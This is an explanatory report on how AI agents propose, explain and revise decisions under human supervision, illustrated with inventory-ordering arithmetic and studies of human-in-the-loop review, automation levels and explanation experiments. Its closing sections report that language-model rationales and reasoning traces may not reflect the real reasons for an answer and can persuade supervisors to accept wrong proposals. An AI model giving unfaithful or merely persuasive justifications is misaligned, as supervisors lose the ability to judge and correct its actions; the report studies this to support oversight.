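# How AI agents propose, explain and revise decisions under human supervision

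## What is a proposal, feedback and revision loop?

A proposal, feedback and revision loop is a way for a person to supervise an AI agent, a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and can carry them out through other software. The agent states what it intends to do and why, the person responds, and the agent reconsiders before acting. For example, suppose an agent handles a shop's orders for a blazer that normally sells 70 a week. On Monday the agent proposes ordering 120, explaining that sales jumped to 120 in each of the last two weeks. The manager objects that a promotion ran during those two weeks and ended on Sunday. The agent lowers the order to 70, the manager agrees, and the agent places the order.

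The following Monday the agent has to order again, and this week's 70 blazers are now part of the situation it faces. A series of choices like this, in which each action changes the situation that later choices face, is a sequential decision. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, write the ordering problem out in its parts. The state is what the decision maker knows at the start of a period: stock on hand, past demand, past orders and their arrivals, and any text about the product or the calendar. The action is the quantity to order. The outcome is that period's profit, which is the margin on units sold minus a charge for units left over. The delayed effect comes from one line of arithmetic:

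next period's stock = max(0, current stock + arrivals − demand)

Unsold units carry over, and customers who find an empty shelf are lost for good. In the hardest version of the problem, an order takes one, two or three periods to arrive, or never arrives, and the decision maker has to infer whether a missing order is late or will never come.

### Why an early mistake costs more

Go back to the blazers and suppose the manager had said nothing. The agent takes the promotion for a lasting rise and needs three weeks of ordinary sales to drop the idea, so it orders 120 in weeks 1, 2 and 3. Those orders land in weeks 5, 6 and 7. From week 4 on it orders as little as it can to work off the surplus. If the shelf is empty at the start of week 5, this is what follows:

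| Week | Arrives | Sells | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 70 | 50 |
| 6 | 120 | 70 | 100 |
| 7 | 120 | 70 | 150 |
| 8 | 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 9 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

At a holding charge of $1 per blazer per week, the mistake costs $390. A newspaper seller who orders 50 copies too many on three days, and pays the same $1 on each unsold copy before throwing it out, loses $150. The extra $240 for the blazers comes entirely from unsold stock carrying over from week to week. The agent had recognised its error before the first surplus blazer reached the shop.

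So a correct objection helps much more in week 1 than in week 6, and a wrong one also does more harm. If demand had risen to 120 and the agent had cut its orders to 70 for three weeks because the manager objected, the shop would have lost 150 sales, or $600 at a margin of $4 each. Later orders would not bring those customers back.

### The terms

The *proposal* is the action the agent puts forward before anything happens, here 120 blazers. The *rationale* is the set of reasons the agent writes for it. These may not be the reasons that led to the number, because a language model can write a sensible argument for a quantity it reached some other way. The rationale still helps the supervisor respond. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, a review of 46 conference papers, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) point out that a person who oversees an agent needs some idea of what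 the agent knows in order to give relevant feedback. The manager could mention the promotion because the rationale showed that the agent had missed it.

*Feedback* is whatever the supervisor says in reply. It can be a fact (the promotion is over), a preference (better to run short in July than to have stock left over), an instruction (make it 70) or a plain no. A fact is far more useful to the agent than a plain no.

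A *revision* is the agent's second decision on the same step, made after reading the feedback, and it may be the same as the first. An *override* is the supervisor replacing the agent's action with another, whether or not the agent agrees. In the blazer case, either could send the same order for 70 units to the supplier, but the agent's proposal the following Monday may differ. An agent that revised because the promotion had ended can use that fact in its next decision. If the manager replaced the agent's number with 70 and nobody recorded why, the agent still has two weeks of sales at 120 in its history and may well propose 120 again.

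*Trust* is the supervisor's belief that the agent will do well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is how far the supervisor's final action follows the agent's proposal. The two can easily diverge. A manager may rate the agent highly but still cut every order it proposes by ten percent out of habit, or distrust it but approve an order anyway because the supplier's deadline is close.

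Reliance also gets harder to measure once the agent can revise. The manager's final order of 70 units differed from the agent's first proposal by 50 units but matched the revised one exactly. Researchers who report reliance in such a loop therefore have to state which proposal they measured it against. Appropriate reliance, meaning that the supervisor follows the agent when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong, is even harder to measure, because in a sequential decision the evidence on who was right may arrive weeks later, mixed with the effects of other orders.

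### Who revises

It is easy to confuse two kinds of revision. In one, a person forms a view, hears advice from an AI system and changes her mind. In the other, the agent forms a view, hears from a person and changes its proposal. Research on the human's change of mind is much older, and a lot of it uses a design from psychology, the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) gives a first answer, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final one. The experimenter works out how much weight the advice received:

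weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the manager first thinks of ordering 70, sees the agent's proposal of 120 and settles on 85, the weight she gave the advice is 15/50, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. People in these experiments tend to stay closer to their own first answer than the quality of the advice warrants.

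The same fraction applies when an agent revises after a person's feedback. The agent began at 120, the manager's remark pointed to 70, and the agent went to 70, so its weight on her feedback was 1. That figure doesn't show whether the agent moved because it had learned of the promotion or because someone had objected. People tend to discount advice, but we can't infer from this how a language model treats an objection, so we need separate evidence on agents that revise after feedback.

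The judge-advisor design, in which a person decides, sees the recommendation and decides again, also has a measurement problem. Baek and colleagues remark that it does not suit settings where earlier choices affect later states. If the manager writes down 70, sees the advice and orders 85, week 2 begins with 85 blazers on the way, and nobody finds out what position she would have been in had she ordered 70. An experimenter can collect a first answer every week, but those answers do not show how her season would have gone without advice. The same problem applies to the agent's discarded 120. To compare the arrangements fairly, researchers have to run a whole season separately under each one, with the same demand each time, and compare the totals.

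*Human Reflection*, published by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives the plainest description of the agent's side of the exchange. It is a design pattern, a reusable recipe for software builders. The agent drafts a plan, shows it and the reasoning behind it to the user or an outside expert, takes comments on which steps to change, and revises the plan until the reviewer approves it. The pattern comes with no experiment of its own, but it lists drawbacks, including vague comments, the resources that repeated rounds use, and users whose skewed views of the world mislead the agent. Approval in this pattern applies to a plan. In a sequential decision, the plan that the manager approved on Monday may be out of date by the next delivery, so the loop in this report runs again at every step.

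### Three modes

Arrangements for supervising an agent differ in who chooses the action and when the human gives input. In advisory mode, the agent makes a recommendation, which it does not revise, and the supervisor chooses the action. In collaborative mode, the agent proposes an action, the supervisor responds, and the agent revises its proposal, acting only once she consents. In autonomous-with-guidance mode, the agent acts at every step, and the supervisor occasionally gives general instructions. Which mode suits a given task depends on more than how good the agent is.

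Baek and colleagues ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants that illustrates the advisory and autonomous-with-guidance modes. Each participant was to play an ordering game with three different products, under a different arrangement for each. In one arrangement, the participant saw the recommendation of a standard inventory formula and entered the order. In another, she also saw a language model's recommendation and written rationale before entering the order. Both arrangements are advisory. In the third, which is autonomous-with-guidance, the language model placed every order itself, and the game paused every four periods so that the participant could type guidance if she wished. The agent never got to reconsider an order after the participant had commented on it, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about collaborative mode.

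### Where the idea comes from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed much of the vocabulary of supervisory control for undersea machines. In the 1970s, commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate, and nobody could build a robot to do their work alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a machine with sensors and a computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally reprograms it or takes over.

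Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) summarise Sheridan's framework as five stages in *The Work Behind Delegation*. The supervisor plans by settling the goals, constraints and strategy, then teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions. She monitors its work and intervenes when the instructions need changing or she has to take more direct control. Afterwards, she learns from what happened. A short loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and a longer one runs from intervening through learning to the next plan. A proposal, feedback and revision loop resembles the short loop, except that the supervisor makes corrections before the action instead of during it, as when the shop manager corrects an order before it goes out.

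That change of timing also affects the supervisor's job. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the jobs that automation was creating as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A loop that requires a response at every step gives the supervisor something to do, but it takes up her time.

Sheridan's stages only partly describe how software developers now supervise coding agents. Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their own agents, asked them to draw their workflow, and identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. In the last stage, developers turn guidance they are tired of repeating into something reusable. The agents had a lot of freedom in carrying out delegated tasks, so the study is closest to autonomous-with-guidance mode.

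Sheridan also left behind a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation, which most people know in the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them. In paraphrase:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
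3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It acts and ignores the person.

Advisory mode sits at about level 4. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to level 3. An AI agent shortened the list of moves in a wildfire-fighting game, and the person picked from what remained. In a study with 1,600 participants, people with this support did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and a little over 2 percent better than the AI agent by itself. Most of the gain over unaided players probably came from the agent's greater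 skill at the game, though the small margin over the agent suggests that the people added something too.

Collaborative mode is closest to level 5, but the match is poor because the person at level 5 can only approve the suggestion or withhold approval. No level has the computer revise its suggestion after learning what was wrong with it. Critics have also objected that a single scale makes every increase in automation look like a loss of human control, and Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the list. Parasuraman and colleagues made the scale more flexible by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) that designers can automate to different degrees. For example, the blazer agent reads the sales data and estimates demand on its own, shares the choice of quantity with the manager, and sends the order itself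 once she consents.

None of this older work included conversation. An operator of an undersea arm built at MIT in the late 1970s programmed it with dedicated buttons for recording a position, gripping with a set force, and repeating the steps if the force reading showed that the nut was still on the bolt. If the arm did the wrong thing, she could press stop, edit the commands or take over with the control stick, but she could not tell the machine why. Ordering formulas have the same limitation. The one that Baek and colleagues used estimates demand from the average and spread of past sales, so two weeks of promotion would raise its estimate, and a user has no way to tell it that the promotion ended on Sunday.

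A language model can take in an instruction like "Go easy on blazers until autumn" and answer with reasons the manager can dispute. But the instruction is less exact than a button, because it contains no quantity and the agent has to supply one. Baek and colleagues say that better ways of turning a person's intent into concrete actions could change how well their guidance mode performs.

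## What happens in a single round?

In a single round the agent decides twice, and the supervisor replies in between. The two decisions differ in what the agent has to work with:

first decision = agent(state, memory)

second decision = agent(state, memory, first decision, feedback)

The memory is whatever the agent kept from earlier rounds. Each decision consists of an action and a rationale. The formulas don't show that the surrounding software must hold the action back until the supervisor replies and store what the agent will need in the next round.

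### The first decision

The ordering agent that Baek and colleagues built makes one call to a language model per period. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software must include everything the model needs in the prompt. Part of the prompt stays the same all season and explains how orders and deliveries work, gives a standard ordering formula and its known weaknesses, and specifies the format of the answer. The software updates the rest each period with the agent's notes from earlier periods, the current stock and shipments, and the order that the formula recommends.

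The model receives a checklist: judge demand from the product description and the calendar, look for overdue shipments, consider the formula's recommendation, and then justify a quantity. It answers in four labelled fields: a full rationale, a summary of one to three sentences for a human reader, an optional note to carry forward, and the order quantity. Because the quantity has its own field, a program can read it without interpreting prose.

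The notes replace a conversation history, which would grow long over a season of about 50 periods. The instructions tell the model to record only new and lasting changes, with figures, and to remove a note once it stops being true. One example is that deliveries take three periods instead of the promised one.

To see how the formula produces a proposal, take an invented shop with one product. Demand averages 100 units a week with a standard deviation of 25, and an order placed this week arrives next week. Each unit sold earns $4, and each unit left over at the end of a week costs $1. The formula sets a target for stock on hand plus stock on the way. That stock has to last until the end of next week, so the target covers two weeks of demand:

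expected demand = 2 × 100 = 200

standard deviation = √2 × 25 ≈ 35.4

service level = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

stock target = 200 + 0.84 × 35.4 ≈ 230

The service level is the share of weeks in which the shop should have enough stock for every customer, given the costs of a lost sale and a leftover unit. The 0.84 converts it into a safety margin, since a normally distributed quantity stays below its mean plus 0.84 standard deviations 80 percent of the time. The shop has 60 units on hand and its records show 140 on the way, for a total of 200, so the agent proposes ordering 30. This is well under the formula's cap on each order, which is about 141 units here.

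The agent can depart from the formula. In one run, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on the way. The model treated several long-overdue orders as lost, lowered the count to 390 and ordered 210. Baek and colleagues tested the formula alone and the model with the formula's recommendation, with no human involved, on 440 cases in which orders could arrive late or never. On average, the formula alone earned 15 percent of the highest conceivable profit, and the model earned 39 percent.

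This basic agent doesn't revise an order within the same period. Its answer goes out as the order, and the next call to the model concerns the next period. For the classroom arrangement in which a participant sees the model's recommendation, Baek and colleagues included a second stage in the prompt, which tells the model to return a revised action if the participant gives feedback. But they report no results for revised recommendations.

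### The pause

Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes how a job can pause for a person to review an AI agent's output. Airflow is open-source software for scheduling data-processing jobs, some of which now contain AI agents. The reviewer sees the agent's output in a chat window and can approve it, reject it or request changes. In recent versions, the waiting job releases its slot on the machine, so a review can take hours without tying up computing capacity.

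The reviewer can't edit the output in this loop. Editing amounts to an override and happens at a separate gate, where she approves, edits or rejects the output once and the agent does not respond.

An agent can also act before the pause. In Apache Airflow, an agent may call tools, such as a database query, while it prepares its output. The documentation explains how to restart a failed job without repeating the side effects of those calls, so side effects can occur before the reviewer sees anything. The shop's agent should therefore have no tool for placing orders while it drafts. It should return a number, and a later step should place the order after the supervisor consents.

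The supervisor also needs information to judge the number by. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* identifies showing the reviewer only the proposed action as one of the mistakes that turn review into a formality. It recommends adding the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the key factors easy to see. Suppose the carrier has phoned the shop to say that it lost 100 of the 140 units. The supervisor can connect the call to the order only if she can see that the agent was counting on all 140. A short summary could include "60 on hand, 140 on the way", which would be enough.

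AWS recommends a safe fallback when nobody replies, typically blocking the action. That works for a bank transfer or a file deletion, but blocking a stock order means ordering nothing. With 100 units lost and demand at 100 a week, the shop would sell out this week and have nothing to sell the next, so even the agent's mistaken order of 30 would be better. A supervisor who expects to be away could approve a modest default order in advance.

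### Four kinds of feedback

If the supervisor replies, she may give the agent a new fact, correct its reasoning, state a preference or simply issue an order. Each kind of reply should change a different part of the decision and carry over to later rounds to a different extent.

A new fact changes the state. When the supervisor reports the lost shipment, the agent should correct the figure for stock on the way from 140 to 40 and recalculate whatever depends on it. The shop now has 100 units on hand or on the way, so the order becomes 230 − 100 = 130. The agent should check such a fact against its own data when it can, but often it can't, and the phone call may be the only evidence. The agent should keep the fact for as long as it is true.

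In a correction of reasoning, the data stay the same but the supervisor objects to how the agent used them. Suppose the agent had overlooked the delivery time and set a target of about 121 units to cover one week of demand. With 200 units on hand or on the way, it would have proposed ordering nothing. The supervisor points out that a new order arrives only next week, so the stock has to cover two weeks. The agent then raises the target to 230 and proposes ordering 30. It should test the objection, because it has all the information the calculation needs and supervisors make reasoning mistakes too. If the correction holds, the agent should use the corrected method in every later round until delivery times change.

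A preference changes what counts as a good result without changing the facts. If the storeroom is nearly full, for example, the supervisor might prefer to treat a leftover unit as costing $4 instead of $1. The service level then falls to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, the safety margin disappears, and the target drops to 200. The agent should order nothing this week, although it still expects to sell 100 units. It should also ask how long the preference applies. If it instead justifies the smaller order by recording that demand is weak, it will keep ordering too little after the storeroom has emptied.

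A language model may not apply a preference accurately. Baek and colleagues varied the costs so that the right service level rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which calls for much more stock. With the formula alone, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47 to 60 percent. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash ordering without the formula, it rose only from 74 to 76 percent. The test is indirect, because the costs were stated in a prompt and no supervisor was present. Still, it would be sensible to have the model translate a preference into a cost and to use the formula for the arithmetic.

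An instruction such as "make it 130" gives no reason. The agent may ask why or point out the consequences, but if the supervisor insists, it should order 130 and log the decision as an override. It should not apply the override to later weeks. An order of 130 is right for a week in which the carrier has lost 100 units, but the right order the week after is 100. The agent also shouldn't store a guess at her reason. If it doesn't know about the lost shipment, it could infer that demand has risen to 150 a week, because the formula would then also give 130. If it recorded that guess as fact, it would overstock the shop for weeks.

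Real messages mix these kinds. In the classroom experiment, some participants gave general guidance to an agent that placed the orders itself. One wrote "demand decreased sharply go one week without ordering", which combines a fact with an instruction that expires after a week. Another, whose shipments kept disappearing, told the agent to "ignore the in-transit inventory". This was reasonable as a correction, because the formula was counting shipments that would never come, but as a standing rule it would cause overstocking, since three out of four orders in that game did arrive. An agent that can reply should ask whether the supervisor means all shipments or only the overdue ones.

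### The second decision

In Apache Airflow, the agent's output leaves the review loop only if the reviewer approves it. If she requests changes, the agent uses her feedback to produce a new output for her to review. By default, she can see up to five outputs, including the first. If she requests changes to the fifth, the job fails without another call to the model. The builder can also set a time limit for all rounds combined, including the time the agent spends rewriting, and the job fails if it runs out.

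*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a similar cycle in which a program called JevAct takes the supervisor's place. Agents handling customer service requests propose steps, and JevAct checks any step that would change a record or hand the customer off without resolving the request. It uses ordinary code to compare the step with the records, and a separate model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. If the step passes, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent receives a message naming the problem and proposes again.

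JevAct discards the rejected proposal before it calls the agent again, so the second decision takes a slightly different form:

second decision = agent(history, feedback)

Because the proposal is no longer in the agent's history, the feedback has to describe what was wrong with it. The agent may disagree and submit the same change to a record again if it believes the change was correct.

JevAct allows two revisions for a change to a record and one for a hand-off. After that, it lets the next proposal through unchecked, so that a faulty check can't block the agent forever. Airflow's loop instead stops the job when the revisions run out. A loop that gives the supervisor the final decision must also stop, because otherwise the agent could get a rejected proposal through by resubmitting it.

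The tests used simulated customers to compare the same models with and without JevAct. On telephone troubleshooting, JevAct raised the share of tasks that a model solved in all three attempts by an average of 17 percentage points across eight models. On airline bookings, the share rose for four of six models and fell for the other two. The troubleshooting gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to real customers.

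In a more informative test of feedback, the researchers used a placebo that sent back every proposed change to a record once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. GPT-4.1 solved 26 percent of the airline tasks in all three attempts without any check, 28 percent with the placebo and 40 percent with the real check, so for this model the content of the feedback mattered. With gpt-oss-120b, the placebo and the real check both raised the figure from 32 to 42 percent, so that model gained as much from a second look alone. When an agent improves its proposal after a supervisor's comment, we therefore can't assume that it used the comment. A second look can also do harm if the agent takes it as a hint to abandon a correct proposal.

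A human supervisor could catch some errors that JevAct misses. In a sample of 101 incorrect changes to records, JevAct's questions failed to flag 42, because they cover company policy and not what the customer wanted. The invented shop's order of 30 would also pass such a check because it follows the formula exactly. Only someone who knows about the carrier's phone call can see that the order is wrong.

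### Carrying out the order and keeping a note

With 100 units lost, the shop has 60 on hand and receives 40 this week. If demand is 100 in both weeks, it sells all of them by the end of the first week under either order. Next week looks like this:

| Order | Arrives | Sells | Left over | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (first proposal) | 30 | 30 | 0 | $120 |
| 130 (revised) | 130 | 100 | 30 | $370 |

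The supervisor's phone call was worth $250 in the first week, but the shop can easily lose that much again. If the software sends the revised order without correcting the stock record, the agent's next input will still list the lost 100 units as on the way, along with the 130 just ordered. These total the target of 230, so the agent will propose ordering nothing when it should order 100. Unless the supervisor steps in again, the shop will have 30 units to sell in the third week and earn $120 instead of $370.

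The best place for this fact is the stock record. A note would help, but it would conflict with the record, and the model would have to choose between them every week.

In a different case, the carrier lost nothing and the agent's first proposal of 30 was right. Last week's sales happened to reach 130, and the supervisor tells the agent that demand has risen to that level. The agent believes her and raises its target to 290 and its order to 90. Demand is still 100, so at the end of next week the shop has 90 units left over instead of 30. Holding the 60 extra units costs $60.

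If the agent then drops the idea, it sees too much stock, orders 40 units instead of 100, and the surplus is gone a week later. If it has stored a note that demand is now 130, it keeps ordering towards 290 and carries the extra 60 units every week. After five such orders, the remark has cost $300, more than the phone call was worth in the first story.

*AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, lists the supervisor's mistake, demand chasing, among four common human biases. With average weekly sales of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, sales reach 130 or more by chance about once every nine weeks.

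Language models make the same mistake on their own. Baek and colleagues describe a run without a human in which demand varied around a constant 100 and happened to reach 145 in one period. The model stored a note about a possible new, higher level of demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The model revised its note several times, first to a new average of about 113 and later to a cooling of the earlier spike, although the variation was random. When demand was stable and deliveries took a fixed, known time, the formula alone did slightly better than the model advised by the formula. A supervisor and an agent can therefore draw the same wrong conclusion from a high week, in which case her consent offers no protection against the error.

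A system can avoid bad notes by keeping none. JevAct never adds its feedback to the conversation history, so old criticisms don't pile up. Apache Airflow ties feedback to the output under review. If a restarted job produces a different output, Airflow prompts the reviewer again instead of reusing her earlier comment. Once she approves, it deletes the feedback kept for restarts. Deleting feedback is reasonable for a sales summary, but in a weekly ordering job the supervisor would have to explain the delivery time every Monday.

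The alternative is to keep notes with limits on them. AWS recommends something similar for standing approvals, where a reviewer approves a type of action once and the agent may then repeat it. It advises tying each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, making it revocable, and logging who approved what and when. The log should be separate from the agent's memory, because an auditor needs every override while the agent needs only what still applies.

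In the shop, a limited note might read: "Supervisor, week 1: demand may have risen to 130. Based on one week. Delete if the next two weeks average below 115." The agent would still order 60 units too many in the first week. But with sales at 100 in each of the next two weeks, it would then delete the note.

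## Does a written rationale help the supervisor judge a proposal?

A rationale can help the supervisor catch a wrong proposal, or it can persuade her to accept one. In the blazer shop, the rationale cited two weeks of high sales, which showed the manager that the agent had missed the promotion. A manager who didn't know about the promotion would have seen those sales as a good reason to order 120.

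To see how the two effects add up, suppose the supervisor either keeps a proposal or changes it:

final accuracy = (share of proposals that are right × share of those she keeps) + (share that are wrong × share of those she corrects)

Suppose the agent is right 80 percent of the time. Without a rationale, the supervisor accepts 80 percent of the right proposals and corrects half of the wrong ones, so 74 percent of final decisions are right. With a persuasive rationale, she accepts 90 percent of the right proposals and corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones. The share of right decisions rises to 78 percent, even though she misses more of the agent's mistakes. If the agent is right only 60 percent of the time, the same change in her behaviour lowers that share from 68 to 66 percent. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make a merely persuasive explanation look useful.

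### Early experiments

Several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in each of them the AI would have done better alone. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 percent of the time on their own and 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87 percent of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score.

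Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. Its recommendations came with a confidence score and, for some participants, an explanation. Each condition had about 100 participants. The experiments used advisory mode with one-off decisions, as do all the others in this section unless stated otherwise.

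People working alone judged beer reviews correctly 82 percent of the time. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, they were right 89 percent of the time, more often than the AI alone. Adding highlighted words as an explanation left their accuracy at 88 percent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

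For book reviews, by contrast, participants' accuracy rose by about 5 percent on the cases the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw such obvious errors learned to rely on the AI less.

The LSAT explanations are the closest to an agent's rationale, because they were written arguments for an answer. But a researcher wrote them, since no program at the time could produce reasonable ones. The researcher condensed a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong ones. Participants who read an argument for a wrong answer had little sign that it was wrong.

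### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. On their account, an explanation reduces overreliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) only if it makes checking much easier.

The researchers tested this with mazes. A simulated AI, set to be right 80 percent of the time, suggested one of four exits. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error.

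In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no reliable difference to overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a line took far less effort than solving the maze. Other participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on) and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They overrelied more than participants who saw the highlighted path, and an exploratory analysis found no difference between the written path and no explanation at all.

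In a further test, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version. In another test, with 114 participants, raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. This suggests that at least some participants who over-relied on the AI were able to question it, since a bonus wouldn't change the behavior of people who couldn't.

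Applied to a supervisor, the account comes to roughly this. Checking a proposal is worth her while if

chance the proposal is wrong × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

When the shop's carrier lost 100 units, catching the error saved $250. If one proposal in ten contains such an error and a check always finds it, a check saves $25 on average, which pays for 25 minutes of the supervisor's time at $60 an hour. Redoing the forecast might take longer than that, but comparing "140 on the way" with the carrier's messages might take two minutes.

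A persuasive rationale also affects the other side of the inequality, the expected benefit of a check. If it convinces the supervisor that only one proposal in a hundred is wrong, a check seems worth $2.50, and she will spend at most two and a half minutes on it. A rationale can make checking quicker but also make it seem less necessary, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. In a sequential decision, the loss avoided also varies. A week 1 proposal that would fill the storeroom for a month if it were wrong deserves a longer check than a proposal in the last week of the season.

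### What happens with language-model rationales

Several experiments published in 2026 repeated the comparison using explanations written by language models. The models named in them are all older than those now in use.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a person earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three groups also saw an explanation from the model, which argued neutrally for one group, persuasively for another and extremely persuasively for the third. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that accuracy would fall as persuasiveness rose, but accuracy didn't change measurably. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often than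 people who didn't, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

This fits the account based on how much effort checking takes. An explanation might say that a student is likely to fail because he studies little and has poor health, and the participant can confirm both facts in the table. But many such students pass, so the explanation gives her a reason to agree with the prediction without letting her check whether it is right.

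Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations had a large benefit on one task and none on another. The task without a benefit was a visual puzzle in which participants picked the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In an experiment with 27 people, accuracy was 37 percent before any help, 50 percent after they saw the AI's answer and 49 percent after they also saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

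The other task was LSAT questions, with 20 people in each group and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw explanations written by ChatGPT-5 scored higher than the 60 percent the AI would have scored alone. This revises the earlier LSAT result, and the comparison is unusually close because the expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues.

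Explanations may help with logic questions and not with puzzles because a reader can compare an argument in words directly with a question in words, but has to match an account of rotating shapes to the picture, much like the written directions through the maze. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason. The gap between the two kinds of LSAT explanation is harder to account for. One guess, which the experiment didn't test, is that the expert deliberately wrote an argument for each wrong answer, while a model defending its own wrong answer may have left the faulty step visible.

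The advantage is large enough to take seriously, but it needs to be replicated. The groups were also small, the participants were university students, and the two tasks used different models and different material. Cohen and colleagues report an identical test statistic for accuracy and for the correction of errors, which suggests a copying mistake in one of them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closest to the work of a supervisor checking a claim against records. Participants checked answers an AI had drawn from documents. They had the full document, passages that a search tool had retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the retrieved passages than with the full document and did about as well. The model's explanation was also quick to use, but people relied on it too much and became less accurate.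 Long answers could make this worse.

Both aids saved time, but in different ways. The passages shortened the search for evidence, which participants still had to judge themselves. The explanation already contained a judgement, and accepting it was easier than going back to the document. A designer who measures only how quickly supervisors approve proposals would miss this difference.

The checking-effort account fits these results fairly well, but if an explanation helps, one can always say afterward that it must have been easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the difficulty of the mazes and explanations in advance. Marusich and colleagues varied persuasiveness instead, and Cohen and colleagues changed too much between tasks to isolate the effect of checking effort.

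None of these participants could object and get a revised answer, and a conversation in which the AI changes its suggestion may work differently. Their decisions also didn't affect each other. Baek and colleagues' ordering game linked decisions, but it can't isolate the rationale's effect either, because participants who saw a rationale also got a different recommendation.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

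A rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action. It can be unfaithful and still contain only true statements.

Many language models also generate a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer. Unlike a rationale written for a reader, a trace is text the model uses while working towards an answer, and it can be long, repetitive and hard to follow. Because it comes first, people often treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against this, citing research showing that models don't always follow their own traces and that the correctness of a trace is only loosely related to the correctness of the answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also generally show users what appears to be a summary of the trace, so readers are another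 step removed from what the model did.

Palod and colleagues compared these kinds of text on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow the subject but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
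| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Rationale for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

They conclude that traces and one-sided rationales persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the figures support this less clearly. Participants who saw the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement. The rise from 54 to 58 percent with a one-sided rationale is a difference of about four judgements, since each percentage is based on about 100. Participants who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but a larger study could easily change the order.

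DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, but another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the rationales afterwards, so the rationales can't be a record of how R1 reached its answers. Participants still rated them as helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answers in 83 percent of cases, compared with 56.5 percent for the traces. Evidently, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful from how helpful it seems.

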